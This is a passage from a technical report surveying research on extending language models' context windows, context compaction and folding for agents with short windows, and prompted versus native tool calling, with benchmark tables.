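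*Frayed RoPE* also explains why compression helps at all. Attention weights must add up to 1, so when no token is relevant to a head, the weight still has to go somewhere harmless. It usually goes to the first token, known as the attention sink. In Llama 3 8B, keys and queries form tight clusters that point in roughly opposite directions, which makes most attention scores negative. The first token's key vector is very short, so its score is near zero and therefore higher than the rest.

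If 4,000 ordinary tokens each score −10 and the sink scores 0, the sink gets 85 per cent of the attention. If ten of those tokens rise to +2, the sink's share falls to about 1 per cent. Something similar happens in Llama 3 on texts longer than its 8,000-token training length. The rotations spread the clusters until they overlap, some scores turn positive, and the sink's share falls towards zero. The head then mixes in information from tokens it should have ignored.

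Interpolation and YaRN compress the angles of the slowly rotating pairs into the range seen in training. This disturbs distant matches, but it also keeps the clusters apart and so prevents a complete breakdown.

### Removing the position signal

Gelberg and colleagues avoid this trade-off by removing RoPE. Their method, DroPE (dropping positional embeddings), deletes the rotations from every layer of a trained model, then trains it further on texts of the original length. The result is a model without position encoding, like those described earlier. On longer texts, DroPE also multiplies the attention scores by a factor that grows with the logarithm of *s*, much like YaRN's temperature.

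RoPE is still useful earlier in training. A half-billion-parameter model trained without it from the start reached a perplexity of 23.77, and one that used it throughout reached 21.72. Removing RoPE for only the last 2 billion of 16 billion training tokens gave 21.73.

SmolLM recovered more than 95 per cent of its original performance on short tasks within 5 billion tokens of this extra training. After the full run, it averaged 53.4 on six short tests, slightly above the original 53.1. On long texts, it found hidden items far more often than the YaRN version, but its average over all of LongBench was only slightly higher, at 13.8 against 13.1.

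Gelberg and colleagues also applied DroPE to Llama 2 7B, using 20 billion tokens. The model's average score on three long-document tasks rose from 20.0 to 26.1, while the best rescaling method without training reached 21.9. They did not compare DroPE with a fine-tuned YaRN model, so these results don't show which method improves a model more for the same amount of training.

Twenty billion tokens is about 1 per cent of Llama 2's original training and eight times what YaRN used for its 128,000-token window, but each token takes less computation to process in a short text. Based on the operation counts given earlier for Llama 2 7B and the speed of YaRN's training, the DroPE run would take roughly 1,000 A100-hours. At $2 an hour, that is about $2,000, compared with $768 for YaRN. A small company could still afford DroPE.

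### Training a model to reason over long texts

Mehta and colleagues used benchmarks that are closer to an agent's work than passkey tests. BABILong questions depend on facts hidden in a long passage, and Mehta and colleagues chose questions that require combining three facts. Multi-Round Coreference Resolution (MRCR) questions are about one exchange in a long conversation that contains several similar ones. LongBench v2 has four-way multiple-choice questions about real documents and code, so guessing would score 25 per cent.

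Randomized YaRN trains a model on short texts but draws the tokens' position numbers at random from a much longer range. It sorts these numbers, so the tokens stay in order with gaps between their positions, and then applies YaRN's formula to them. The range starts small and grows during training. PoSE's developers had found random gaps between tokens harmful, but Randomized YaRN beat PoSE on both tests at 128,000 tokens. Growing the range gradually seems to help, since the average MRCR score on longer texts fell from 72.7 to 66.5 without it.

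The table compares YaRN without training, ordinary fine-tuning with YaRN, and Randomized YaRN. Every length in the table is longer than the fine-tuning texts, which had up to 8,000 tokens for BABILong and MRCR and up to 32,000 for LongBench v2. Qwen2.5's original window is 32,000 tokens and Olmo3's is 64,000.

| Test and model | Length | Untrained | Trained | Randomized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BABILong, Qwen2.5-7B | 32,000 | 18.0 | 86.2 | 93.4 |
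| | 64,000 | 20.0 | 82.3 | 90.2 |
| | 128,000 | 21.3 | 67.2 | 83.9 |
| BABILong, Olmo3-7B | 64,000 | 19.3 | 78.0 | 87.2 |
| | 128,000 | 16.7 | 67.2 | 76.7 |
| MRCR, Qwen2.5-7B | 32,000–64,000 | 24.2 | 61.9 | 72.8 |
| | 64,000–128,000 | 11.4 | 44.1 | 68.8 |
| MRCR, Olmo3-7B | 32,000–64,000 | 9.7 | 36.5 | 39.7 |
| | 64,000–128,000 | 6.5 | 11.9 | 19.5 |
| LongBench v2, Qwen2.5-7B | 64,000–128,000 | 30.8 | 36.9 | 38.5 |
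| LongBench v2, Olmo3-7B | 64,000–128,000 | 19.4 | 35.8 | 41.8 |

Much of the improvement on BABILong comes from learning the task. At 8,000 tokens, well inside its original window, Qwen2.5's score rose from 22.0 with untrained YaRN to 89.5 after ordinary YaRN training. LoRA training without YaRN scored 90.2 at 64,000 tokens, higher than trained YaRN's 82.3, but fell behind at 128,000.

The comparison between trained YaRN and Randomized YaRN better isolates the effect of length, because both learned from the same examples. Randomized YaRN's advantage is largest on long synthetic tests. It also raised the score of a larger model, Qwen3-14B, from 55.1 to 81.9 on the longest MRCR conversations. On LongBench v2's real documents, the gain at the longest lengths was 1.6 points for Qwen2.5 and 6.0 for Olmo3. Extending a model for general agent work is likely to bring gains closer to these than to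 the BABILong figures.

### Choosing which layers to extend

The right recipe also depends on the model's design. Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues (2026), in *Mellum 2 Technical Report*, describe an open-weight coding model from the software company JetBrains. Three of every four layers are local layers with a window of 1,024 tokens. The developers extended the model from 8,192 to 131,072 tokens and compared three recipes on RULER at 64,000 tokens:

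| Recipe | RULER score at 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|
| YaRN in the full-attention layers only | 0.64 |
| A higher RoPE base in every layer | 0.52 |
| RoPE left unchanged | 0.33 |

Distances in the local layers never exceed 1,024 tokens, so a longer window adds no new rotation angles there, and changing RoPE in those layers only disrupts what they learned. The full-attention layers do need RoPE changed. With it unchanged, the score collapsed beyond 32,000 tokens despite training on long texts. A prompt-formatting problem lowered the question-answering scores, so Kojic and colleagues treat the figures as a ranking rather than a measure of the model's full ability.

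They also found that training past about 30 billion tokens added little, since scores at every length were by then within about a percentage point of their final values at 117 billion. Replacing part of the training data with a mixture that had worked for another developer lowered scores by 2 to 3 points. Thirty billion tokens is still 12 times what YaRN used, so the shortest training runs may end before a model has learned all it can from long texts.

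### What short tasks lose

An extended model can also become worse at tasks that fitted the old window. The experiments that compared YaRN with its predecessors included short tests on LLaMA 7B after a 16-fold extension and 400 training steps:

| Version | MMLU | ARC-Challenge (science questions) | HellaSwag (sentence completion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 35.7 | 51.0 | 77.8 |
| Interpolation | 25.9 | 44.8 | 70.2 |
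| NTK-aware | 27.7 | 47.4 | 73.9 |
| NTK-by-parts | 32.7 | 48.5 | 76.6 |
| YaRN | 30.0 | 48.1 | 77.2 |

MMLU questions have four options, so guessing scores about 25%, and interpolation left the model barely above that. YaRN kept about half of the original model's margin over guessing. NTK-by-parts did better on MMLU than YaRN, so the attention temperature that YaRN adds may lower scores on short texts.

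Losses were smaller on Llama 2. Besides the drop of about two points on MMLU reported earlier, the 7-billion-parameter model with a 128,000-token window lost one point on ARC-Challenge and gained 0.6 on HellaSwag. A developer can avoid these losses by keeping the original weights for short prompts and loading the extended version only when a record is too long for the original window. This takes some engineering work but no further training.

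### Decline inside the original window

Some of the weakness on long texts is not caused by extending the window. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3, on simple tasks whose difficulty stayed the same as the input grew. Performance fell with length in every experiment. It fell faster when the question and the hidden answer used less similar wording, and when the text contained statements that nearly answered the question.

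One experiment used 306 questions about a user's past chats. The full history averaged about 113,000 tokens, while a shortened version with only the relevant parts averaged about 300. All four model families did better with the short version. Letting the models reason before answering improved results on both versions but didn't close the gap. Claude models had the largest gap, mainly because they often declined to answer when unsure. In an agent, declining would usually do less harm than a confident mistake.

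In another experiment, models had to copy a list that repeated one word up to 10,000 times, with one different word inserted. Accuracy fell as the list grew, and some models began to produce unrelated text. Because the task needs no reasoning or search, this result suggests that exact copying also becomes less reliable as the list gets longer.

Chroma sells retrieval technology, which gives it a commercial reason to highlight the weaknesses of long prompts, but it published its code. It extended the Qwen models' context windows from 32,768 to 131,072 tokens with YaRN, so their results combine the effects of the extension with those of long prompts. It tested the other models with their developers' own windows.

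Newer evidence is mixed. In the experiments by Mehta and colleagues, Olmo3's MRCR score without any fine-tuning fell from 21.3 at 4,000–8,000 tokens to 8.7 at 32,000–64,000, all inside its original window. Training on the task raised the scores, but they still fell with length, from 72.4 to 36.5 over the same range with trained YaRN. Qwen2.5's score, however, rose from 38.9 on the shortest conversations to 46.5 near the end of its original window, and Gemini 1.5 Pro had lost only two points on RULER by 128,000 tokens. The decline is common but its size varies greatly, and the models tested are older than the strongest available in late 2026.

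A model with an extended window can usually do no better than one designed for long texts, whose performance may itself decline as the text gets longer.

### From test scores to working agents

Hsieh and colleagues warn that they could not check whether RULER's synthetic tasks predict performance on realistic ones, and they recommend also using more realistic tests where those exist. The gap between test and actual use is wider for agents, because most of these benchmarks supply one long text and grade one answer, while an agent builds up its text over many steps. Some of that text is the agent's own earlier writing, including its mistakes.

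An agent could do worse than its benchmark scores suggest, because an early misreading can send every later step in the wrong direction. It could also do better, because an agent that fails to find a file name 60,000 tokens back can list the directory again, while a model that fails the same lookup on RULER gets a zero for it.

The scores also don't measure how much of a long record an agent needs. In Chroma's chat experiment, models scored higher with 300 well-chosen tokens than with 113,000, which suggests that a short window with good selection could serve an agent better than a long window without it. But Chroma chose those 300 tokens using labels that already marked the relevant passages, and a working agent has no such labels.

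## Agent experiments with the window kept short

Someone using a short-window model can have the harness choose what goes into the window at each step instead of lengthening it. Researchers have tested this by giving capable agents a small context budget and counting the tasks they still complete. These experiments are the most direct evidence on whether a short window limits an agent.

### Four ways to fit a long job into a short window

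Suppose an agent repairing a large program has opened twenty files and run the tests twice, and its context window is now full. The simplest remedy is truncation, in which the harness deletes the oldest exchanges, including the first files the agent opened, and leaves the latest steps unchanged. Compaction instead replaces the older exchanges with a summary of, for example, which files matter and which repair failed.

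Folding shortens the context one finished subtask at a time. If the agent spent thirty steps finding the function that reads dates, the harness removes those steps once the search is over and keeps only the function's location. The agent can also write notes to a file or database outside the window and search them later.

These methods have different drawbacks. In *From Long Context to Selective Memory*, Gou (2026) classifies deletion as an irrecoverable loss and warns that summaries drop details and conditions. A summary might record that the tests pass but omit that they do so on only one operating system. Notes can keep the exact wording, but a mistaken note may mislead the agent for the rest of the job, and the model has to process every retrieved passage again.

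### Context-Folding: 32,000 tokens against 327,000

*Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2025) compared several of these methods on one model, ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B. It used 150 questions from BrowseComp-Plus, which an agent answers by searching a fixed collection of documents, and the 500 tasks of SWE-Bench Verified, in which an agent repairs real software.

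The folding agent has two extra tools. It calls `branch` with instructions for a subtask, then works on it in a temporary part of the record. When it finishes, it calls `return` with a short message, and the harness deletes everything in the branch except that message. In one example, folding four branches reduced a 107,000-token record to 6,000 tokens.

The short-window agents had a window of 32,768 tokens. Those with summaries or folding could fill that window up to ten times, so they could process as much text in total as the agent with a 327,680-token window. The table gives the percentage of tasks each agent completed before and after reinforcement learning.

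| Agent | BrowseComp-Plus, untrained | Trained | SWE-Bench Verified, untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32K, plain record | 28.6 | 44.6 | 43.6 | 48.0 |
| 32K, summaries | 38.6 | 52.7 | 48.8 | 55.0 |
| 32K, folding | 42.0 | 56.7 | 49.2 | 56.4 |
| 32K, folding with its own rewards | – | 62.0 | – | 58.0 |
| 327K, plain record | 47.8 | 54.0 | 55.2 | 57.4 |

With a plain record and no extra training, the agent scored 19 percentage points lower on BrowseComp-Plus and 12 points lower on SWE-Bench Verified with the short window than with the long one. This seems to be largely because its work ended early. The agent made 3.8 tool calls per search question with the short window and 10.8 with the long one.

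Better context management alone recovered a good part of the performance lost to the short window. On BrowseComp-Plus, summaries recovered about half of the loss and folding about 70 per cent. On SWE-Bench Verified, each recovered a little under half. An agent with only an improved harness therefore still trails the long-window version by 6 to 9 points.

Training the agents improved scores at least as much as managing their context did. The best and worst 32K agents are 33.4 points apart on BrowseComp-Plus. Folding added 13.4 of those points, ordinary reinforcement learning 14.7, and the special rewards for folding 5.3. On SWE-Bench Verified, they added 5.6, 7.2 and 1.6 points respectively.

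The folding agent's 62.0 per cent and the long-window agent's 47.8 are not a fair comparison, because only the folding agent had the extra training. After ordinary training, the long-window agent scored 54.0 per cent on the search questions and 57.4 on the software tasks. With the same kind of training, the folding agent scored 2.7 points higher on the search questions and 1.0 lower on the software tasks. Chance could easily explain both gaps, since the sampling error is about 4 points on the 150 search questions and 2 points on the 500 software tasks. After training, a window ten times as long made little difference on these tasks.

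The special rewards, which Sun and colleagues call FoldGRPO, teach the agent to keep its main record short. A successful attempt earns 1 and a failed one 0. The method also penalises failed tool calls, branches that stray from their subtask, and work done outside a branch once the main record fills half the window. Ordinary training lowered the share of search runs that finished within the limit from 80.6 to 73.8 per cent, while FoldGRPO raised it to 93.5 per cent.

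Folding also helped more on longer tasks. As Sun and colleagues combined more easy questions into one task, up to 50, the folding agent's advantage over a plain-record agent with a one-million-token limit grew. The folding agent opened an average of 32.6 branches on the 50-question tasks, although it had trained with at most ten.

This training is more expensive than the window extensions described earlier. It ran for 50 steps, each with 32 tasks and eight attempts per task, for a total of 12,800 attempts and, at about 100,000 tokens per attempt, 1.3 billion tokens. Scaling up roughly from YaRN's first training round gives 1,000 GPU-hours for a model of this size, or $2,000 at the rental price assumed earlier. Generating the attempts and running the tools would cost extra.

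Such training can also fail. Shao, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *FoldAct*, point out that a summary becomes part of what the model reads next. When a summary leaves out something important and the attempt fails, training on that failure can make later summaries even worse. Their remedy is to train the model to act on a summary much as it would on the full record. This raised the share of exactly correct answers on one question-answering test from 26.7 to 29.5 per cent but made no real difference on another.

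### Smaller budgets in AppWorld

A 32,768-token window is still eight times as long as a 4,096-token one. In *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, Min, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested shorter histories, with budgets from 16,000 tokens down to 2,000. They used AppWorld, a set of simulated apps for everyday tasks such as payments, music and files, which an agent operates by writing short pieces of code. MiniMax-M3, a 2026 model with a one-million-token window, both acted as the agent and wrote the summaries.

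Compaction happens repeatedly in such a run. Let *z*ₜ be the history the agent has at step *t*, *a*ₜ its action and *o*ₜ the result. With a budget of *B* tokens and a summariser *C*, the next history is

$$z_{t+1} = \begin{cases} z_t \oplus (a_t, o_t) & \text{if this fits within } B \\ C\big(z_t \oplus (a_t, o_t)\big) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where ⊕ means adding text to the end. After the first compaction, *z*ₜ already contains a summary, so the next one summarises a summary. Anything lost in the first round can't return unless the agent looks it up again.

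On 147 tasks, truncation did as well as summaries or slightly better at budgets of 16,000, 8,000 and 4,000 tokens. But at the tightest budget, summaries scored 72.8 per cent and truncation 42.2 per cent. Neither matched the full record at any budget. Truncation probably did so well at the three larger budgets because the apps keep their data, so an agent that has lost a list of payments can request it again.

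A separate set of 168 test tasks measures how much performance the agent loses with a 4,096-token budget. On these tasks, summaries did beat truncation. The standard summary prompt comes from OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, and TRACE is the improved prompt Min and colleagues developed.

| History | Average success (%) | Solved in both of two runs (%) | Average on the 63 hard tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
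| Full record | 85.7 | 77.4 | 75.4 |
| Truncation | 63.7 | 53.0 | 33.3 |
| Standard summaries | 71.4 | 59.5 | 60.3 |
| TRACE summaries | 77.1 | 67.3 | 63.5 |

With the small budget, truncation lowered success on easy tasks only from 95.6 to 92.1 per cent, but it more than halved success on hard tasks. In the first set of tasks, shrinking the budget hurt performance more on those that took more steps with the full record, even with summaries.

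Compaction made agents less successful and less reliable. With it, the agent sometimes failed some tasks that it had solved every time without it. Occasional failure is a weak way to limit agents, because a user can often run the agent again. With standard summaries, the agent solved 83.3 per cent of the test tasks at least once in two runs.

### How summaries make an agent lose its place

The agent can look up AppWorld's data again, so missing facts can't fully explain these losses. Min and colleagues think agents also lose track of where they are in a job. A summary turns the raw, ordered record of what happened into a list of facts and plans, which makes it harder to tell what to do next.

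They first tested this at the last decision in each run, sampling ten possible next actions with each version of the history. The agent ended the task in 44.6 per cent of samples with a 2,000-token summary, 66.6 per cent with the full record and 77.2 per cent with truncation. With the summary, it often kept working after it should have stopped.

A second test measured how much recent events still influenced the agent after compaction. Min and colleagues compared the agent's likely next actions with those it would take given the full record, on a scale where 0 means no difference. The difference was 0.149 when the agent kept the latest exchanges word for word, 0.233 when a summary replaced them, and 0.289 when they were missing. By this measure, the summary kept only about 40 per cent of the original text's influence.

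They also restarted the apps from 590 points where compaction had occurred and let the agent continue both with and without the new summary. With the summary, the agent made more calls that the apps rejected at the first step, about one extra for every nine compactions. It also began repeating calls it had already made. The tests don't show whether the summary left out information the agent needed or the agent failed to use information the summary contained.

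TRACE uses these errors to improve the summary prompt. For each of 12 difficult compactions, it generates three summaries and checks which leads to the fewest rejected or repeated calls. A language model compares the best and worst summaries and proposes five new prompts, and TRACE keeps the one that gives the most reliable results on development tasks. Because this changes no weights, it takes far less compute than training the agent. TRACE recovered about 40 per cent of the success that the agent lost with standard summaries.

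The same prompt worked even better on another model, Kimi-K2.7-Code, which scored 82.7 per cent with the full record, 46.1 with standard summaries and 84.5 with TRACE. Part of the advantage may come from details about AppWorld in the prompt, including the names of specific app functions and where to find personal contacts. The test tasks were new but used the same apps, so the prompt might help less with other apps.

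### A closer look at individual compactions

In a second study, Min, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations*, measured the harm from each compaction separately. They defined it as

$$H = P(\text{success} \mid \text{history before compaction}) - P(\text{success} \mid \text{history after compaction})$$

with no further compaction in either case. If a job succeeds 8 times in 10 from the earlier history and 5 times in 10 from the summary, *H* is 0.3. They proved that the average sum of *H* over all the compactions in a run equals the total success rate lost to compaction.

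Most of the harm came from a few compactions. Of 197 compactions in AppWorld runs by the OpenAI model GPT-5.6 Luna, 151 made the rest of the job longer, but only 12 added more than five steps. Eleven reduced the chance of success by more than 50 percentage points. A harness might therefore avoid much of the damage by improving a few summaries.

The method, PAIR, finds the harmful compactions and uses them to revise the summary prompt. The table shows average success over three runs with GPT-5.6 Luna. OfficeBench tests how well the agent works with documents, spreadsheets and email. In τ²-Bench Retail, the agent serves simulated shop customers under company rules. In the last test, the agent answers eight questions by searching.

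| Test | Full record | Truncation | Standard summaries | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | 84.1 | 53.2 | 78.6 | 84.7 |
| OfficeBench | 82.1 | 62.1 | 76.5 | 81.1 |
| τ²-Bench Retail | 85.8 | 64.2 | 74.2 | 80.8 |
| Eight questions | 40.9 | 14.0 | 37.2 | 39.3 |

PAIR nearly eliminated the loss on three of the four tests. It also restored reliability on AppWorld, where the share of tasks solved in all three runs was 79.8 per cent with PAIR, 78.6 with the full record and 68.5 with standard summaries.

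PAIR used about as many tokens in total as an agent with the full record on AppWorld, 15 to 19 per cent fewer on OfficeBench and about 12 per cent more on τ²-Bench Retail. Truncation was wasteful because the agent kept recovering information it had lost. On AppWorld it took 30 steps on average, compared with 12 for an agent with the full record.

The agents in these experiments needed windows larger than their token budgets, because the budgets covered only the history that the harness could replace. In AppWorld, the budget was 4,096 tokens, but the largest input in a PAIR run averaged about 9,000, including the fixed instructions and the latest exchange. A model with a 4,096-token window would have needed shorter instructions. In OfficeBench, the budget was 2,048 tokens and the largest input averaged 3,890, which would just fit a 4,096-token window, with little room for the reply.

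### Agents trained to keep a small memory

In *MemAgent*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters to answer questions about long texts through an 8,192-token window. The model reads the text in pieces of 5,000 tokens and, after each piece, rewrites a memory of at most 1,024 tokens. The rest of the window holds the question, the output and the formatting. After the last piece, the model answers from its memory alone.

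The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly by the trained 7-billion-parameter model, the ordinary model, and a 14-billion-parameter version with a stated window of one million tokens.

| Text length | MemAgent 7B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B, 1M window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7,000 tokens | 81.3 | 52.3 | 60.2 |
| 112,000 | 79.7 | 32.8 | 50.0 |
| 896,000 | 74.2 | 1.6 | 0.0 |
| 3.5 million | 71.9 | – | – |

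At 3.5 million tokens, MemAgent had rewritten its memory about 700 times and lost only 9 points. However, it already led by 29 points at 7,000 tokens, where memory matters little, so learning to answer this kind of question accounts for much of its advantage. Without reinforcement learning, the method still beat the ordinary models on this test, but its accuracy fell substantially as the texts grew.

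The task is also easier than most agent work in one respect, because MemAgent is given the question before it starts reading and can evaluate each passage by whether it helps with the answer. When an agent repairs software, the importance of a detail from step three may not become clear until step forty.

In *MEM1*, Zhou, Qu and colleagues (2025) trained an agent that chooses its own actions. After each search, it writes a new internal state that combines its reasoning with what it needs to remember, and the harness deletes the old state and search results. Zhou and colleagues trained it on pairs of questions and tested it on up to 16 at once. The table gives the average number of correct answers. Every version except the last has 7 billion parameters.

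| Version | Correct out of 2 | Correct out of 16 | Largest input with 16 questions (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full record | 0.27 | 0.17 | 4,330 |
| MEM1's format, untrained | 0.26 | 0.40 | 1,330 |
| The same, with a searchable database | 0.29 | 0.73 | 1,880 |
| MEM1 | 0.71 | 1.97 | 1,040 |
| 14B model, full record | 0.73 | 0.57 | 3,840 |

MEM1 matched a model twice its size when given two questions and did much better when given 16, with about a quarter as much text in view. It still answered only two of the 16 correctly, though a limit of 20 turns left barely one search per question. The untrained agent also did slightly better on 16 questions with the short record than with the full one, so a short window does little harm to a model that can't use a longer record well.

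The database row is the best evidence here on notes kept outside the window. The database improved the untrained agent's score but lengthened each run from 22 seconds to 91.

On WebShop, a simulated shopping site, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 25.5 with the full record and 13.8 when the harness used MEM1's short format. Adding the searchable database brought the score back to 24.5 without any training. A version of MEM1 trained for this site scored 70.9 with inputs that peaked at about 800 tokens on average.

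*Recursive Language Models* (2025) proposes another way to keep most of a text outside the window. The model explores the text through a program, reads fragments of it, and starts new calls to answer smaller questions. *State Representation and Termination for Recursive Reasoning Systems* (2026) reports that this system still performed well at one million tokens on OOLONG, a test of long-text reasoning, while models that read everything at once got substantially worse.

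*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes a similar design that keeps separate contexts in a stack. The model is given only the top context, which contains the current subproblem, and passes back only the answer. A subproblem can open further subproblems, which Context-Folding doesn't allow. The window needs to hold only one piece of the job at a time, if the job divides into pieces small enough to fit.

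### When the agent can't look it up again

Most of these tests favour short windows because the agent can recover lost information by repeating a search or reopening a file. It can't do that with a live price from an hour ago or something a person said on the phone, so a bad summary can lose that information permanently.

τ²-Bench Retail may show a mild form of this problem. It is the test where PAIR left the largest gap, 5 points below the full record. The agent can query the shop's database again, but a customer's wishes appear only in the conversation. Scores varied considerably between runs, however, and company rules or other features of the test could also explain the gap.

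A harness can reduce this risk by saving the original record to disk before writing the summary. The information then still exists, but the agent has to detect that the summary left something out and find it in the saved record. In the compaction experiments, the summary was the only record of earlier steps.

Computer use through screenshots is a harder case, because images take up so much room. Epoch AI, a research organisation, assumes 250 tokens per image and two images per second. A million-token window then holds

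$$\frac{1{,}000{,}000}{250 \times 2} = 2{,}000 \text{ seconds} \approx 33 \text{ minutes}$$

of computer use. At the same rate, 10 million tokens would cover about six hours, while a 4,096-token window would hold only eight seconds.

Epoch AI is concerned with whether an agent can learn a job from its own work history, the way a new employee picks up habits that nobody writes down. Text summaries lose some of this tacit knowledge. A short window is a more serious obstacle to this kind of learning than to a single task such as completing a booking, where the agent can look at the screen once per action and discard most images afterwards. A 4,096-token window has room for 16 images of this size if it holds nothing else, and screens full of text may need more tokens per image.

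### Models that nobody trained as agents

Most of the best results come from models that were already good agents. Seed-OSS completed more than half of the software tasks before Sun and colleagues trained it further, and MiniMax-M3 completed most AppWorld tasks. Shortening such a model's window isolates the effect of the window, but the model keeps its skill at planning, calling tools and choosing what to remember. A model that its developer had deliberately limited to answering questions might lack all three skills, so these results may not apply to it.

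Even strong agents differ in how well they work from summaries. MiniMax-M3 and Kimi-K2.7-Code were 3 points apart on AppWorld with the full record, but 25 points apart with the same standard summary prompt. A tool-like model could do worse than either, or its score could fall less because it had less skill to begin with, as the results for the untrained 7-billion-parameter agent suggest.

Someone with the model's weights could also train the missing skills. MEM1 was trained by reinforcement learning from a base model, one trained to predict text but not yet to follow instructions, and this worked better than starting from the instruction-trained version. But Zhou and colleagues note that their method needs clear, checkable rewards, which question answering and online shopping provide but many open-ended tasks don't.

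## Inference experiments: tool calls from models without tool-call tokens

Most of the models in the experiments above had learned a special format for calling tools. A tool call is only text that a harness interprets, so the user of a model released without such a format can pick one, describe it in the prompt and write a few lines of code to recognise it.

### One weather query in four formats

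Suppose a user asks whether to take a coat in Oslo, and the harness offers a function called `get_weather` that takes the name of a city. The model could ask for the weather in any of these ways:

| Format | What the model writes | How the harness recognises it |
|---|---|---|
| Native call | a reserved token that opens a call, then `{"name": "get_weather", "arguments": {"city": "Oslo"}}`, then a token that closes it | looks for the reserved tokens |
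| JSON requested in the prompt | `{"name": "get_weather", "arguments": {"city": "Oslo"}}` | tries to parse the reply as JSON |
| Natural language | Look up the weather in Oslo. | matches the words before the city name |
| Code | `print(get_weather("Oslo"))` | runs the line in a restricted environment |

In all four cases, the harness runs the same function with the same argument, and the agent loop continues. The advantage of native calls is that the model has already been trained on the format. With the other three, the prompt has to include instructions for the format, and the harness may miss a call with a misspelled name or treat a remark about the weather as a call.

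Agents wrote tool calls in plain text before native tool calling became common. *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) traces the tool loop to ReAct, a 2022 method that alternates reasoning with actions.

### Prompted calls with few tools and with many

Lei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MCPVerse*, compared the two approaches on 250 tasks with real tools for jobs such as checking flights, querying databases and editing files. For prompted calling, they put the tool descriptions in the system prompt and asked for calls as a plain JSON list. The model had only the tools a task required in the easier setting and more than 220 tools in the harder one. The table gives success rates in per cent for seven of the ten models.

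| Model | Few tools, native | Few tools, prompted | 220 tools, native | 220 tools, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 62.3 | 35.6 | 62.4 | 15.1 |
| GPT-5 | 68.1 | 68.3 | – | – |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 56.6 | 55.1 | 52.1 | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 46.8 | 45.8 | 32.2 | 24.9 |
| Qwen3-235B-2507 | 44.8 | 49.7 | 53.2 | 38.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 42.1 | 45.5 | 37.7 | 26.9 |
| Qwen3-30B | 27.7 | 28.9 | 18.9 | 20.7 |

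With few tools, nine of the ten models scored within 5 points of their native result, six higher and three lower. The sampling error on 250 tasks is about 3 points, so chance could explain most of these differences, including the small gain for Qwen3-30B.

Claude 4 Sonnet was the exception, often inventing a tool's response instead of waiting for the real one, although the prompt told it not to. Lei and colleagues blame a mismatch between their format and the one Claude had learned in training. If they are right, a model with no tool training might avoid this problem, because it has not learned a competing format. A harness can also guard against invented results by stopping the model's output at the end of each call.

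With 220 tools, prompting lowered the scores of four of the other five models by 7 to 15 points. That matters less for a model with a short window, which couldn't fit that many tools anyway. The tool descriptions take up about 44,000 tokens, or 200 per tool, so a 4,096-token window could hold about 20 of them and nothing else. A harness could search for relevant tools and show the model only those, but the search makes mistakes. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 39.8 per cent when a search program chose its tools, compared with 52.1 when it had all of them.

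### Long conversations and models with no tool training

A larger gap appears when the model has to make calls over several turns of conversation. Sassella, Chizzola and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian & International Open-source LLMs*, used the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a standard test of whether a model calls the right function with the right arguments. These are some of their results, in per cent:

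| Model | Calling | Single-turn, curated requests | Single-turn, real users' requests | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | native | 65.4 | 66.8 | 37.0 |
| GPT-5 nano | prompted | 76.7 | 63.6 | 0.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | native | 84.2 | 81.1 | 30.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | prompted | 85.2 | 70.4 | 7.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | prompted | 84.5 | 63.1 | 0.4 |
| DeepSeek-MoE 16B | prompted | 10.2 | 4.6 | 0.0 |
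| Minerva 7B | prompted | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The prompted Llama models did as well as Qwen3-8B on the curated requests. Both Llamas also support native calling, but the results list them only with prompting, so they don't show how much prompting helped. *Small Reasoning Models are Instruction Followers in Function Calling* (2026) argues more broadly that special tags and rigid formats cause small models to make formatting errors, and that these models choose tools more accurately when a call is an ordinary reply to an ordinary instruction.

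GPT-5 nano gives the cleanest comparison because it was tested with both native tool calls and prompting. Prompting raised its score by 11 points on curated requests but left it almost unable to handle multi-turn tasks. This is the strongest evidence here that losing the native format can hurt an agent. The loss isn't inevitable, though. The full-size GPT-5 scored the same with either method on MCPVerse, where two thirds of the score comes from tasks that take about five steps or more. Model size, the prompt or the kind of task may explain the difference.

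DeepSeek-MoE and Minerva are the closest examples of the limited model this report is about. Sassella and colleagues list both as having no tool calling and a window of about 4,000 tokens, and a prompt did little to get either to use tools. Both are also weak in general. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, DeepSeek-MoE solved 51.5 per cent and Minerva 9.0, compared with 85.7 for Llama 3.1 8B. The missing format therefore can't be the only explanation for their failure.

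Moonlight, a stronger model that also lacks tool training, solved 73.3 per cent of the maths problems but scored only 2.2 per cent on curated tool requests through the native interface. The results don't include a prompted score, which would have helped show whether the unfamiliar format caused the low score.

### Getting the model to call at all

A model that can write a tool call may still answer from memory. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski measured how often this happens by giving open-weight models 504 multiple-choice questions about molecules, along with tools that could answer each one exactly. In a plain-text loop, Qwen3-8B called a tool in 84 per cent of attempts, Llama 3.1 8B in 89 per cent and Mistral Small 24B in 90 per cent. With native calling, all three called a tool every time.

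The wording of the question strongly affected whether Qwen3-8B called a tool. When asked how many heavy atoms one molecule had, it used the tool and answered correctly with four of the five wordings. The fifth wording showed the molecule before the question, and the model counted the atoms itself and got the answer wrong. Across all the questions, the share of attempts in which it called a tool varied by 43 percentage points between wordings.

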